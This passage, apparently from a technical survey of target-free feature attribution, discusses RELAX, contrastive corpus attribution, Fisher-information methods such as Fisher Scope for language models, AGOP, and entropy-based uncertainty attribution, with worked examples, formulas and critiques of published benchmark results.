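For the three-class example, with masks that keep or remove each feature with equal probability, the RELAX scores are (0.890, 0.890, 0.931) on logits and (0.899, 0.899, 0.866) on probabilities. The irrelevant feature still scores highest on logits, so ignoring length doesn't solve that problem. On probabilities it scores lowest, but its score isn't zero because a feature with no effect gets the average similarity over all masks. Only the differences between RELAX scores are therefore informative.

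Wickstrøm and colleagues compared RELAX with the average of all units' gradients on three encoders. For an encoder trained with SimCLR, RELAX's highest-scoring pixel fell on an object in 68.7 percent of PASCAL VOC photographs, compared with 59.9 percent for the averaged gradients. Thirteen people each chose their preferred map for ten images, and 79 of the 130 votes went to RELAX, 29 to a variant of it and 21 to three gradient methods. However, averaging gradients with equal weights is a weak baseline, since units with opposite signs can cancel. People also like maps that follow an object's outline, whether or not the encoder relies on the whole object.

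The variant, U-RELAX, sets a pixel's score to zero if the similarities behind it vary too much from mask to mask. This improved a faithfulness score for two of the encoders, from 18.3 to 23.6 and from 20.2 to 22.9, but lowered it for the third, from 21.3 to 18.3. *REPEAT* (2024) points out that this variation describes the spread of the scores, not how certain it is that a pixel matters. The number of masks also affects the error. Wickstrøm and colleagues state that with 3,000 masks each score is within 0.01 of its true value with 99 percent probability, but their formula gives about 0.03. Reaching 0.01 would take about 26,500 masks.

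### Are large activations the important ones?

Multiplying one hidden unit's activation by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights for that unit by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. But the unit's term in the label-free sum becomes 100 times as large, because the activation used as its weight and its attribution map both grow tenfold. The size of an activation therefore cannot by itself show how much the rest of the network depends on it.

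This problem occurs in language models. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined the hidden layers of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 768 units. In XLNet's last layer, one unit had an average activation of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. In the two layers before it, a single unit contributed over 99 percent of the average cosine similarity between random words. Timkey and van Schijndel also set individual units to zero and measured the KL divergence between the model's word predictions before and after. The units that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the predictions in the same way, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer.

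These large units also varied a lot. If they were constant, their maps would be zero and they would do no harm. Removing one unit from XLNet's last layer changed the similarities between words so much that the new values explained only 2.8 percent of the variance in the old ones. A label-free map of such a layer would mostly explain a handful of units, and Timkey and van Schijndel found that these units tracked a word's position and punctuation.

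Gur, Ali and Wolf (2021), in *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization*, describe a related effect in image classifiers that they call saliency bias, in which strong activations dominate the explanation and hide the evidence for other objects. They correct for it inside the network's layers when producing maps for a chosen class, so their work only suggests that weighting outputs by activation would cause the same bias.

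The objection is more serious for some uses of the representation than for others. A search engine that ranks documents by inner product depends most on the large units, so a label-free map should emphasise them. For a hidden layer, the next layer can rescale any unit, so the weights should reflect what the next layer responds to. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each unit, by subtracting its average over many inputs and dividing by its standard deviation, and this brought cosine similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity. Standardising also removes the effect of rescaling a unit. But it treats every unit as equally important, which may not be true either, and it is not invariant to rotation, because it depends on the choice of axes.

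### Choosing what to compare the input with

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, point out that label-free attribution and RELAX both explain why an input's representation resembles itself. This can credit features that merely distinguish the image from meaningless noise. One remedy is to subtract the average similarity to a set of other inputs, called the foil. With cosine similarity, the weights then become

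$$w = \frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{f(x^{(k)})}{\|f(x^{(k)})\|},$$

where $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(m)}$ are the foil inputs. A unit that is large for every input mostly cancels, which deals with part of the problem of large activations. If the foil is a random sample of the training data, the user still doesn't have to choose a target.

Their full method, COCOA, also replaces the input's own representation with those of a "corpus", a set of examples that the user picks, such as pictures of dogs. The corpus serves as a target, so COCOA is not target-free. But with a few examples, the user can ask about a class the model never learned to predict.

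Lin and colleagues tested these options on encoders for ImageNet photographs, CIFAR-10 and X-rays of bones and joints. Their insertion and deletion tests tracked the probability that a classifier on top of the representation assigned to the corpus class. All the images belonged to that class, and all the methods used cosine similarity. Each cell shows the insertion score (higher is better), then the deletion score (lower is better).

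| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free IG | 0.362 / 0.136 | 0.403 / 0.249 | 0.631 / 0.513 |
| Label-free IG with a foil | 0.377 / 0.125 | 0.401 / 0.243 | 0.690 / 0.453 |
| COCOA with IG | 0.422 / 0.119 | 0.386 / 0.230 | 0.807 / 0.330 |
| RELAX | 0.396 / 0.160 | 0.630 / 0.283 | 0.704 / 0.600 |
| RELAX with a foil | 0.424 / 0.141 | 0.632 / 0.279 | 0.730 / 0.534 |
| Random scores | 0.269 / 0.268 | 0.329 / 0.329 | 0.624 / 0.629 |

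The foil helped in nearly every case, most clearly on the X-rays. On all three datasets, RELAX had better insertion scores than label-free integrated gradients but worse deletion scores, so neither is more faithful by both measures. On the X-rays, label-free integrated gradients was barely better than chance at insertion. COCOA did best in most columns, but it had an advantage because its corpus came from the class whose probability the test tracked.

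When the corpus came from a different class, the label-free methods did no better than random scores and often did worse. On the X-rays, label-free integrated gradients had an insertion score of 0.394, against 0.406 for random scores and 0.647 for COCOA. The label-free methods show what makes an image resemble itself, which need not be what makes it resemble a corpus from another class, so these results are not really a failure.

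Models that compare two inputs can also spread the explanation over both of them. *Integrated Jacobians*, a method that *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) surveys, extends integrated gradients to pairs of texts and gives a score to each pair of words, one from each text. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) applies it to CLIP, a pair of encoders that give matching images and captions similar representations. The score for feature $i$ of input $s$ and feature $j$ of input $t$ is

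$$A_{ij} = (s_i - r^s_i)\Big(\sum_k J^s_{ki}\, J^t_{kj}\Big)(t_j - r^t_j),$$

where $r^s$ and $r^t$ are the baselines and $J^s$ and $J^t$ are the encoders' Jacobians, averaged along the two paths. The scores add up to the inner product of $f(s) - f(r^s)$ and $f(t) - f(r^t)$. This equals the similarity itself only if the baselines contribute nothing, and the exact version of the method requires fine-tuning the model. An approximate version works on any existing model.

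Comparing the three-class input with itself, on logits, shows how this relates to label-free attribution:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows sum to the label-free scores of 6, 6 and 7. The matrix also shows that a third of feature 1's score comes from its overlap with feature 3, which a single list of scores would not reveal. But its size grows with the square of the number of features.

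Other recent work on embeddings still uses a chosen target. *Is Reasoning Always Useful?* (2026) studies a model that writes reasoning before it embeds a query. The paper applies integrated gradients to the query's similarity to the correct result and to a plausible wrong one, then compares the two scores for each word of the reasoning. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) studies image encoders trained to place pictures of the same class close together. It trains a linear classifier on the representation and explains its classes with Grad-CAM. The resulting maps tended to be more faithful than those of ordinary classifiers and more stable under small changes to the image, but they varied less from class to class.

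## Measuring change in the whole predicted distribution with Fisher information

Label-free attribution compares output vectors, so its scores depend on whether those vectors contain logits, probabilities or activations. Comparing predicted distributions with the KL divergence removes that dependence. A feature is then important if a small change to it greatly changes the predicted distribution, regardless of which classes become more or less likely.

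### From the KL divergence to a matrix

Let $p_c(x)$ be the probability of class $c$ at the input $x$, and let $\delta$ be a small change to the input. The divergence between the predictions before and after the change is

$$D(\delta) = \sum_c p_c(x)\,\big[\log p_c(x) - \log p_c(x+\delta)\big].$$

At $\delta = 0$, its gradient is $-\sum_c p_c \nabla \log p_c$, the same weighted sum of log-probability gradients that cancelled earlier.

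The second derivatives do not cancel completely. Writing $g_c$ for $\nabla \log p_c$ and differentiating again gives

$$-\sum_c p_c \nabla^2 \log p_c = -\sum_c \nabla^2 p_c + \sum_c p_c\, g_c g_c^\top.$$

The first sum on the right is zero because the probabilities sum to one. What remains is the Fisher information matrix of the input:

$$F(x) = \sum_c p_c\, g_c g_c^\top, \qquad D(\delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta.$$

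This is the exact matrix of second derivatives of $D$ at $\delta = 0$, but computing it takes only first derivatives of the network. Liu and colleagues explain that, by the chain rule, the network's second derivatives are multiplied by the gradient of the KL divergence, which is zero at $\delta = 0$.

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, express the matrix through the Jacobian of the probabilities. The equivalent formula with the Jacobian $J$ of the logits is

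$$F(x) = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J,$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. From right to left, $J$ turns a change in the input into a change in the logits, and the matrix in the middle determines how far that change moves the distribution. If all the logits rise by the same amount, the middle matrix gives zero. The shared part of the logits therefore has no effect on $F$.

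For the three-class example at the input (1, 1, 1), the matrix is

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0.996 & -0.877 & 0 \\ -0.877 & 0.996 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising feature 1 by 0.1 should then produce a KL divergence of 0.00498, and the true value is 0.00499. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.00500, so their order hardly matters for nearby predictions, although it mattered a lot for the distant ones compared earlier. The approximation is less accurate for large changes. It gives a divergence of 0.498 for removing feature 1, but the true value is 0.418.

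### Diagonal, trace and leading eigenvector

An attribution map needs one score per feature, and $F$ has an entry for every pair of features. The simplest solution is to use the diagonal, which is (0.996, 0.996, 0) in the example. Each entry measures the effect of changing one feature alone, and it equals

$$F_{ii} = \sum_c p_c \left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 - \left(\sum_c p_c \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}\right)^2.$$

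This is the variance of the feature's column in the logit Jacobian when we draw the class from the model's predicted distribution. Feature 3 scores zero because its column, (1, 1, 1), doesn't vary.

The diagonal leaves out how features interact. Raising features 1 and 2 together by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of about 0.001, because A and B gain equally and only C loses. Raising one and lowering the other gives about 0.019. The diagonal also depends on units. Recording a weight in grams instead of kilograms makes its entry a million times smaller. Shu and Zhu (2019) raise this objection to measuring sensitivity by the size of the Jacobian in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*. Multiplying each diagonal entry by the squared difference between the feature's value and a baseline would remove the dependence on units, but it would again require choosing a baseline.

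The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is useful when a feature consists of many numbers. A language model represents each token by an embedding, a vector of perhaps two thousand numbers, and the trace of that token's block of the matrix gives the token a single score. Liu and colleagues show that this score is proportional to the average KL divergence caused by adding small random vectors of a fixed length to the embedding.

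The leading eigenvector is the direction in which a step of a given length changes the prediction most. In the example it is (1, −1, 0), scaled to length one, and its eigenvalue of 1.873 is 94 percent of the trace. Moving along it shifts probability between A and B, the two tied classes. The direction (1, 1, 0), which shifts probability between C and the other two, has an eigenvalue of only 0.119. Unlike the diagonal, the eigenvector shows that features 1 and 2 have opposite effects on the balance between A and B. It doesn't show which feature supports A, because its negative is also a leading eigenvector. Zhao and colleagues needed a sign because they wanted to fool the network, so they chose the one that increases the loss for the correct label. This works for an attack but reintroduces a target. The leading direction can also change abruptly when the two largest eigenvalues are close.

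With two classes, all of this reduces to something familiar. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, by Sengupta and Anastasio, points out that $F$ has a rank of at most $C-1$ for $C$ classes, and derives the two-class formula

$$F(x) = p_1 p_2\, \nabla s\, \nabla s^\top,$$

where $s$ is the difference between the two logits. The diagonal then ranks features exactly as the absolute gradient of either class's probability does. For a two-class model, doing without a target changes nothing in the ranking and loses the signs.

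Fisher scores share the main weakness of plain gradients, which is that they can be near zero even for a feature that determines the prediction. At the input (5, 0, 1), the example model assigns A a probability close to 1 because of feature 1, but the diagonal entries for features 1 and 2 are both below 0.0004. The scores are also not complete.

Computing the matrix takes one gradient per class. Nobody needs to store it in full, which for a photograph would mean billions of entries. Zhao and colleagues find the leading eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a trial vector by $F$, using

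$$F\eta = \sum_c p_c\,(g_c^\top \eta)\, g_c,$$

and rescaling the result. For ImageNet's thousand classes, they replaced the full sum with a random sample of about 200 classes drawn from the prediction. This cut the time from 47.8 to 3.2 seconds per image.

### Fisher Scope for language models

Even that would be slow for a language model with a vocabulary of over a hundred thousand tokens. Fisher Scope, the method of Liu and colleagues, needs only one backward pass because it applies the Fisher matrix near the end of the network instead of at the input.

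The last layer of a language model produces a hidden state $y$, a vector of a few thousand numbers. An unembedding matrix $W$, with one row per token in the vocabulary, turns it into logits: $z = Wy$. The Fisher matrix of the hidden state is therefore

$$F_y = W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W,$$

which depends only on $W$ and the prediction. Its leading eigenvector $u_1$ is what Liu and colleagues call the principal Fisher direction. The software keeps $u_1$ fixed, computes the gradient of $u_1^\top y$ with respect to every input embedding, and scores token $t$ by the length of its gradient:

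$$\mathrm{score}_t = \|u_1^\top J_t\|,$$

where $J_t$ is now the Jacobian of the hidden state with respect to the embedding of token $t$. The score is the furthest that a small change of fixed length to the token's embedding could push the hidden state along $u_1$. It has no sign. On one example, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass 0.069.

Two related methods use the same formula but replace $u_1$ with a different vector. Semantic Scope uses the target token's row of $W$, which gives the ordinary gradient of that token's logit. Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ and explains how sharply the prediction peaks.

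Fisher Scope keeps one term of a longer sum. The trace for token $t$ is

$$\mathrm{tr}(F_t) = \sum_i \lambda_i \|u_i^\top J_t\|^2,$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $u_i$ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $F_y$. Treating the three logits of the example as the hidden state gives $u_1 = (1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and scores of (1.414, 1.414, 0), in agreement with the diagonal. But suppose the model had a fourth feature, currently at zero, that raised the logits of A and B by 2 each. Increasing it would take probability away from C, and its diagonal entry would be 0.237. Its Fisher Scope score would be zero, because it has no effect on the trade between A and B.

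As with label-free attribution, $u_1$ also depends on the scale of the hidden units. Rescaling a unit without changing any prediction can change $u_1$, though the trace for each token would stay the same.

### Tests on six language models

Liu and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA contains stories whose last word a reader can guess only from the wider context. IWSLT2017 contains German sentences from TED talks with English translations, and the task was to predict the last word of the translation. For each attribution method, they replaced the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens with zero vectors and recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct word. They combined the three changes into an AOPC score. Their sign convention is the opposite of the one given earlier, so more negative scores are better.

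| Model and dataset | IG | Input × gradient | Semantic Scope | Temperature Scope | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.30 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, translation | −1.04 | −1.04 | −1.06 | −1.09 | −1.08 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.16 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, translation | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, LAMBADA | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.68 | −1.86 | −1.77 |
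| Qwen2.5 1.5B, translation | −1.36 | −1.35 | −1.24 | −1.38 | −1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.55 | −1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, translation | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.01 | −1.20 | −1.15 |
| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.64 | −1.66 | −1.67 |
| Gemma-3 1B, translation | −0.87 | −1.36 | −1.30 | −1.29 | −1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.78 | −1.78 | −1.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.06 | −0.99 | −1.20 |

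The better of Fisher and Temperature Scope significantly outperformed the better of the two baselines, integrated gradients and input × gradient, in 10 of the 12 settings. On translation with Qwen2.5 1.5B, the difference was not significant (p = 0.12), and on translation with Gemma-3 4B, integrated gradients did clearly better.

The winning margins are small, at about 3 to 12 percent of the baseline's score. Picking the better Scope in each setting also inflates the result, because the choice and the test used the same passages, although the baselines had the same advantage. This selection probably doesn't explain the overall pattern, since by average score Fisher Scope alone beats both baselines in 11 of the 12 settings and Temperature Scope alone in nine.

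The benchmark is less informative about integrated gradients in general, because Liu and colleagues tested only one version. They used an all-zero baseline and 20 points along the path, and scored each token by the length of its attribution vector, which loses completeness. This version did very badly on some models. For example, on LAMBADA with Gemma-3 1B it scored −0.69, against −1.56 for input × gradient, which needs only one gradient. To find out why, they plotted the gradients along the path for one sentence. Near the baseline, the gradients were large and fell mostly on the earliest tokens. They attribute this to attention sinks, which are tokens at the start of a text that attract attention regardless of their content. The diagnosis is plausible, but they did not try other baselines or more points.

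The results also depend on how the test removes tokens. In a second run, Liu and colleagues replaced tokens with the model's padding token, which normally fills unused space. The rankings for LLaMA and Qwen held up. For translation with Gemma-3 4B, integrated gradients lost its lead, scoring −0.42 against −0.46 for Fisher Scope and −0.48 for Temperature Scope. The first run had replaced tokens with zero vectors, which match the all-zero baseline of integrated gradients and may have favored it. But Fisher Scope also lost its large lead over integrated gradients on LAMBADA with Gemma-3 1B, where their scores went from −1.67 and −0.69 to −0.80 and −0.81. The Gemma results therefore provide little evidence that either method is better.

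Methods with no access to the correct word do surprisingly well on a test that tracks the correct word's log-probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that change the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on most, and that following the distribution finds these tokens more reliably than following one logit. The closest comparison to Fisher Scope is Semantic Scope, which differs only in the vector it uses. Fisher Scope has the better average in all 12 settings.

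The benchmark also can't rule out that some of Fisher Scope's advantage comes from ignoring changes shared by all logits, rather than from doing without a target. All the methods that received the correct word explained its logit, while the test measured its log-probability. A logit method gives credit to a token that raises every logit equally, but Fisher Scope doesn't, and removing that token leaves the log-probability unchanged. Adding the gradient of the correct word's log-probability to the comparison would separate the two explanations.

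Liu and colleagues also checked whether a single eigenvector is enough. With LLaMA-3.2 1B on LAMBADA, $u_1$ accounted for about 37 percent of the sum of the eigenvalues on average, and the first ten eigenvectors for about 65 percent. But using up to 256 eigenvectors improved the AOPC only slightly, and it multiplied the number of backward passes by the number of eigenvectors used. The omitted eigenvectors seem to matter little for ranking tokens in this setting.

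They recommend Fisher Scope mainly for predictions with many acceptable answers, but LAMBADA tests that case poorly because its passages lead to one particular word. The preceding text often determines the last word of a translation, too. The evidence for open-ended predictions is a few worked examples, such as the line of Dante, where Fisher Scope linked each English word to several Italian ones. In an easier passage, by contrast, it linked "world" to "mondo".

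### Medical images

Medical classifiers often have only two or three classes, so computing every class's gradient is cheap. Sengupta and Anastasio use the leading eigenvectors of $F$ to split an image $x$ into two parts that add up to the original:

$$x_{\mathrm{sens}} = U_K U_K^\top x, \qquad x_{\mathrm{comp}} = x - x_{\mathrm{sens}}.$$

The columns of $U_K$ are the top $K$ eigenvectors, where $K$ is the smallest number whose eigenvalues add up to at least a chosen share of the total. Small changes along the directions in $x_{\mathrm{sens}}$ affect the prediction most. Sengupta and Anastasio stress that the result is not an ordinary attribution heatmap and does not separate relevant from irrelevant anatomy.

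They trained two standard networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, on three tasks: telling healthy retinas from two kinds of disease, detecting enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, and finding a faint artificial blob in simulated brain scans. They then replaced 1, 2 or 3 percent of the pixels with random noise, choosing those with the largest values in $x_{\mathrm{sens}}$ in one run and those with the smallest values in $x_{\mathrm{comp}}$ in another. They divided the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, in the second run by its score in the first. A good map should give a high ratio. The Fisher method had the highest ratio for every task and network, ahead of DeepSHAP and five Grad-CAM-type methods.

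Only on the retina task can the method rank pixels differently from a plain gradient. The other two tasks have two classes, so $F$ has only one eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue, and $x_{\mathrm{sens}}$ is a scalar multiple of it. The pixels of $x_{\mathrm{sens}}$ therefore have the same ranking as the absolute gradient of the logit difference. Sengupta and Anastasio did not compare their method with plain gradients or integrated gradients. Grad-CAM's coarse maps put it at a disadvantage when the test damages only 1 percent of the pixels.

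Each rival method drew its highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels from the same map, but the Fisher method drew its lowest-ranked pixels from $x_{\mathrm{comp}}$. Removing one or two directions from an image of 65,536 pixels probably leaves it almost unchanged, so the smallest values in $x_{\mathrm{comp}}$ would mostly be pixels that were already near zero. The ratios may be high partly because adding noise to those pixels does little harm.

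On the X-rays, VGG16's map was concentrated around the edges of the heart and ResNet18's was more spread out, although the two networks were about equally accurate. The maps also changed greatly when the images were altered slightly to mislead the classifier, and the new maps for retinas and X-rays had almost no correlation with the originals. Sengupta and Anastasio expected the maps to change because the matrix describes the model's behaviour only near one input, and they do not count these changes as evidence of faithfulness.

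### Average gradient outer products

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) looks much like a Fisher matrix. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, turns it into an attribution method for image classifiers. For $n$ training images, the matrix is

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \nabla z_{\hat y^{(s)}}(x^{(s)})\, \nabla z_{\hat y^{(s)}}(x^{(s)})^\top,$$

where $\hat y^{(s)}$ is the class that the model predicts for image $s$. Each image contributes the gradient of one logit, so $M$ does not combine all the outputs. In the terms used here, AGOP attribution is a predicted-class method.

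Using logits also gives credit to the shared part. In the three-class example, if the model predicts A for half of the training inputs and B for the other half, the diagonal of $M$ is (2, 2, 1). Averaging the Fisher matrices over the same inputs would give feature 3 a score of zero.

Katakam's AGOP-Global method uses this diagonal directly as the attribution map. It needs no further computation at prediction time, but every image gets the same map, so the map describes the model and dataset rather than any individual prediction. AGOP-Weighted multiplies the absolute gradient for each image by the square root of the diagonal, which favours pixels that mattered across the training set.

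The tests used images in which the relevant pixels were known, and measured the overlap between those pixels and the highlighted ones, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. On tiny synthetic images with a shape in a fixed place, AGOP-Weighted scored 0.314 and integrated gradients 0.218. When the shape multiplied the background instead of adding to it, AGOP-Global scored 0.337 and integrated gradients 0.048, below the 0.060 for random scores. When the shape moved and rotated, integrated gradients scored 0.540, AGOP-Weighted 0.233 and AGOP-Global 0.080. Averaging over the training set helps only when the evidence is always in the same place.

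On CLEVR-XAI, a set of realistic rendered scenes, neither AGOP-Weighted nor integrated gradients beat random attributions on overlap. AGOP-Weighted scored 0.129, integrated gradients 0.109 and random attributions 0.130. Katakam reports that the advantage carries over to this dataset, where AGOP-Weighted scored 18 percent higher than integrated gradients. On the deletion test, both methods did about as well as chance, with 0.480 for AGOP-Weighted and 0.479 for both integrated gradients and random attributions. AGOP-Global did beat chance on overlap, with 0.149, but SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, scored higher, at 0.179.

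### Earlier work on the same matrix

Liu and colleagues' claim to be the first to explain the full distribution can hold only for gradient methods, and even there most of the mathematics is older. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) already computed the leading eigenvector of the KL divergence's second-derivative matrix with respect to the input, which is the leading eigenvector of $F$. In *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), Miyato, Maeda and colleagues emphasise that computing this direction needs no label, so they could use it on unlabelled data. They used it to train models whose predictions stay steady along it, not to explain predictions.

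Zhao and colleagues applied the same matrix to attacking networks and detecting attacks, and *Model-centric Data Manifold* (2021) used it to describe the geometry of data as a classifier represents it. Shu and Zhu came closer to attribution, since one of their aims was to locate the vulnerable areas of an image. They computed the Fisher matrix over all classes, but used it to rescale the gradient of an objective function $f$ that the user chooses:

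$$\mathrm{FI} = \nabla f\, F^{+}\, \nabla f^\top,$$

where $F^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. The result does not depend on the units of the features, an advantage over the diagonal and over Fisher Scope, but it requires a target.

Some earlier methods did produce maps from Fisher information. Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, used the matrix for the network's weights instead of its input, and scored each pixel by how much noise in that pixel would change it. Their formula sums over all the classes, but it examines the matrix along one direction, which they computed from the predicted label. *A Functional Information Perspective on Model Interpretation* (2022) scores feature $i$ for a single class $y$ by the average of

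$$\frac{(\partial f_y / \partial x_i)^2}{f_y}$$

over random variations of the input. If $f_y$ is the class's probability, adding this expression up over all classes gives exactly the diagonal entry $F_{ii}$. The method was therefore one sum away from being target-free.

Gradient-free methods for explaining the whole predicted distribution date back further than the distribution-aware methods of 2023, such as SHAP-KL. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) makes a class-independent map of how much information each pixel gives the classifier, and a second map for a chosen class.

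The claim to be first therefore holds only in the narrow sense that none of these earlier works used the Fisher matrix over all outputs to score the input tokens of a language model. The new part of Fisher Scope is the shortcut that makes this practical. It finds the sensitive direction in the hidden state and traces it back to the tokens in a single pass.

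## Attributing the model's uncertainty

A change in entropy shows whether the model has become more or less certain, whereas Fisher information measures only how strongly a feature can move the predicted distribution. Entropy is a single number that depends on every class probability, so it can replace the class score in the integrated-gradients formula. The resulting map is signed and complete, and the user doesn't have to choose a class.

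### Integrated gradients on entropy

In the three-class example, entropy falls from 1.099 at the baseline to 0.885 at the input. Integrated gradients assigns −0.107 to each of features 1 and 2, and zero to feature 3. The negative scores mean that both features reduced the model's uncertainty by making class C unlikely.

Because the probabilities sum to one, the gradient of the entropy simplifies to

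$$\nabla H = -\sum_c \log p_c\, \nabla p_c.$$

This is a weighted sum of the probability gradients, with larger weights for unlikely classes. The weights differ unless the prediction is uniform, so the terms don't cancel as they do in a plain sum. The shared part of the logits has no effect, and each step along the path takes only one backward pass.

However, entropy does not depend on which class is likely. At (1, 0, 1) the model gives A a probability of 0.787, and at (0, 1, 1) it gives B the same probability. Entropy is 0.666 at both points, although the KL divergence between the two predictions is 1.361. Integrated gradients of the entropy from the first point to the second gives (0.149, −0.149, 0). Removing feature 1 raises entropy and adding feature 2 lowers it by the same amount, so the scores sum to zero even though the most likely class changes from A to B.

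The baseline can also change the sign of a score. With the baseline (1, 0, 1), where the model favours A, the map for the input (1, 1, 1) is (0, 0.220, 0). Feature 2 raises the uncertainty here because it creates a tie between A and B, whereas from the all-zero baseline it lowered the uncertainty because it helped rule out C. A user who wants to find out what confuses a model therefore needs a baseline at which the model is confident.

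### Noisy data and limited knowledge

A model can be unsure because the data are ambiguous or because it has seen too few similar examples. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, following common usage. Telling them apart requires several plausible versions of the model, such as networks trained from different random starts. If $p^{(s)}$ is the prediction of version $s$ and $\bar p$ is the average prediction, then

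$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_s H(p^{(s)})}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\Big[H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_s H(p^{(s)})\Big]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

If two networks both give outputs A and B a probability of one half each, all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one network is certain of A and the other is certain of B, the average prediction is the same, but all the uncertainty is epistemic. More training data could resolve the uncertainty in the second case but not in the first.

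Integrated gradients is linear, so the epistemic map equals the total entropy map minus the aleatoric map. Perez and colleagues, who knew of no earlier attempt to trace uncertainty this way, applied the method to a classifier of dogs and cats. In one photograph, the positive scores fell on a leash and a human hand.

### A path through realistic images

Integrated gradients with a blank baseline nevertheless did poorly in most of their tests. Perez and colleagues give two reasons. The scores depend heavily on how far each pixel is from its baseline value, and the images along the path don't resemble the training data, which adds noise to the map. The model's prediction for a blank image may also have high entropy, in which case the scores don't account for all the uncertainty at the input.

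Perez and colleagues replace both the baseline and the path. They use a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder turns such codes back into images. The method has four steps:

1. Starting from the code of the input image, search for a code whose decoded image resembles the input but which the classifier assigns to the same class with near certainty. This image is the baseline.
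2. Search for a second code whose decoded image matches the input as closely as possible.
3. Move in a straight line between the two codes and decode each point, which gives a sequence of realistic images. A short straight path in pixel space then covers the remaining difference from the real image.
4. Add up the gradient of the entropy along this path.

In both searches, a penalty keeps the codes close to those the autoencoder considers typical. For a path $\gamma(\alpha)$ from the baseline to the input, the score of pixel $i$ is

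$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial H(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

Since the baseline has almost no entropy, the scores add up to nearly all of the entropy at the input.

The quantity the method explains does not depend on a target class, but the first step uses the predicted class. This matters most when the model is least certain. In the three-class example, the tie is attributed to feature 2 with a baseline that favours A and to feature 1 with a baseline that favours B. A tiny change in the input can therefore shift the entire attribution from one feature to the other.

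The experiments covered handwritten digits, small pictures of clothes, and three yes-or-no questions about celebrity faces: whether the person is smiling, has arched eyebrows or has bags under the eyes. In the main removal test, Perez and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring pixels and recorded the largest fall in entropy reached as blurring progressed. The table gives this fall as a share of the original entropy, after blurring up to 5 percent of the image's approximate information content for digits and clothes, and up to 10 percent for faces.

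| Method | Digits | Clothes | Smile | Eyebrows | Eye bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, plain baseline | 0.508 | 0.196 | 0.085 | 0.104 | 0.131 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.631 | 0.217 | 0.185 | 0.233 | 0.195 |
| IG, confident baseline | 0.872 | 0.431 | 0.215 | 0.244 | 0.179 |
| Generative path | 0.866 | 0.386 | 0.389 | 0.278 | 0.233 |
| CLUE | 0.289 | 0.076 | 0.031 | 0.050 | 0.010 |

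CLUE, an earlier method, also generates a similar image with lower uncertainty, but scores pixels by how much the two images differ.

For digits and clothes, the confident baseline accounts for the whole improvement, and a straight path from it does slightly better than the generative path. The generative path helps with faces, though the gain is large only for smiles. The size of the autoencoder mattered little above a certain point. On a fresh sample of digits, entropy fell by 0.738 with a latent code of four numbers, 0.868 with 32 and 0.884 with 259.

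Two features of the test make the results less conclusive. Perez and colleagues tuned the strength of the blur for each task, and found that very strong blur made every method look worse. The face classifiers also have only two classes, so their entropy depends on a single probability $p$:

$$\nabla H = \log\frac{1-p}{p}\,\nabla p.$$

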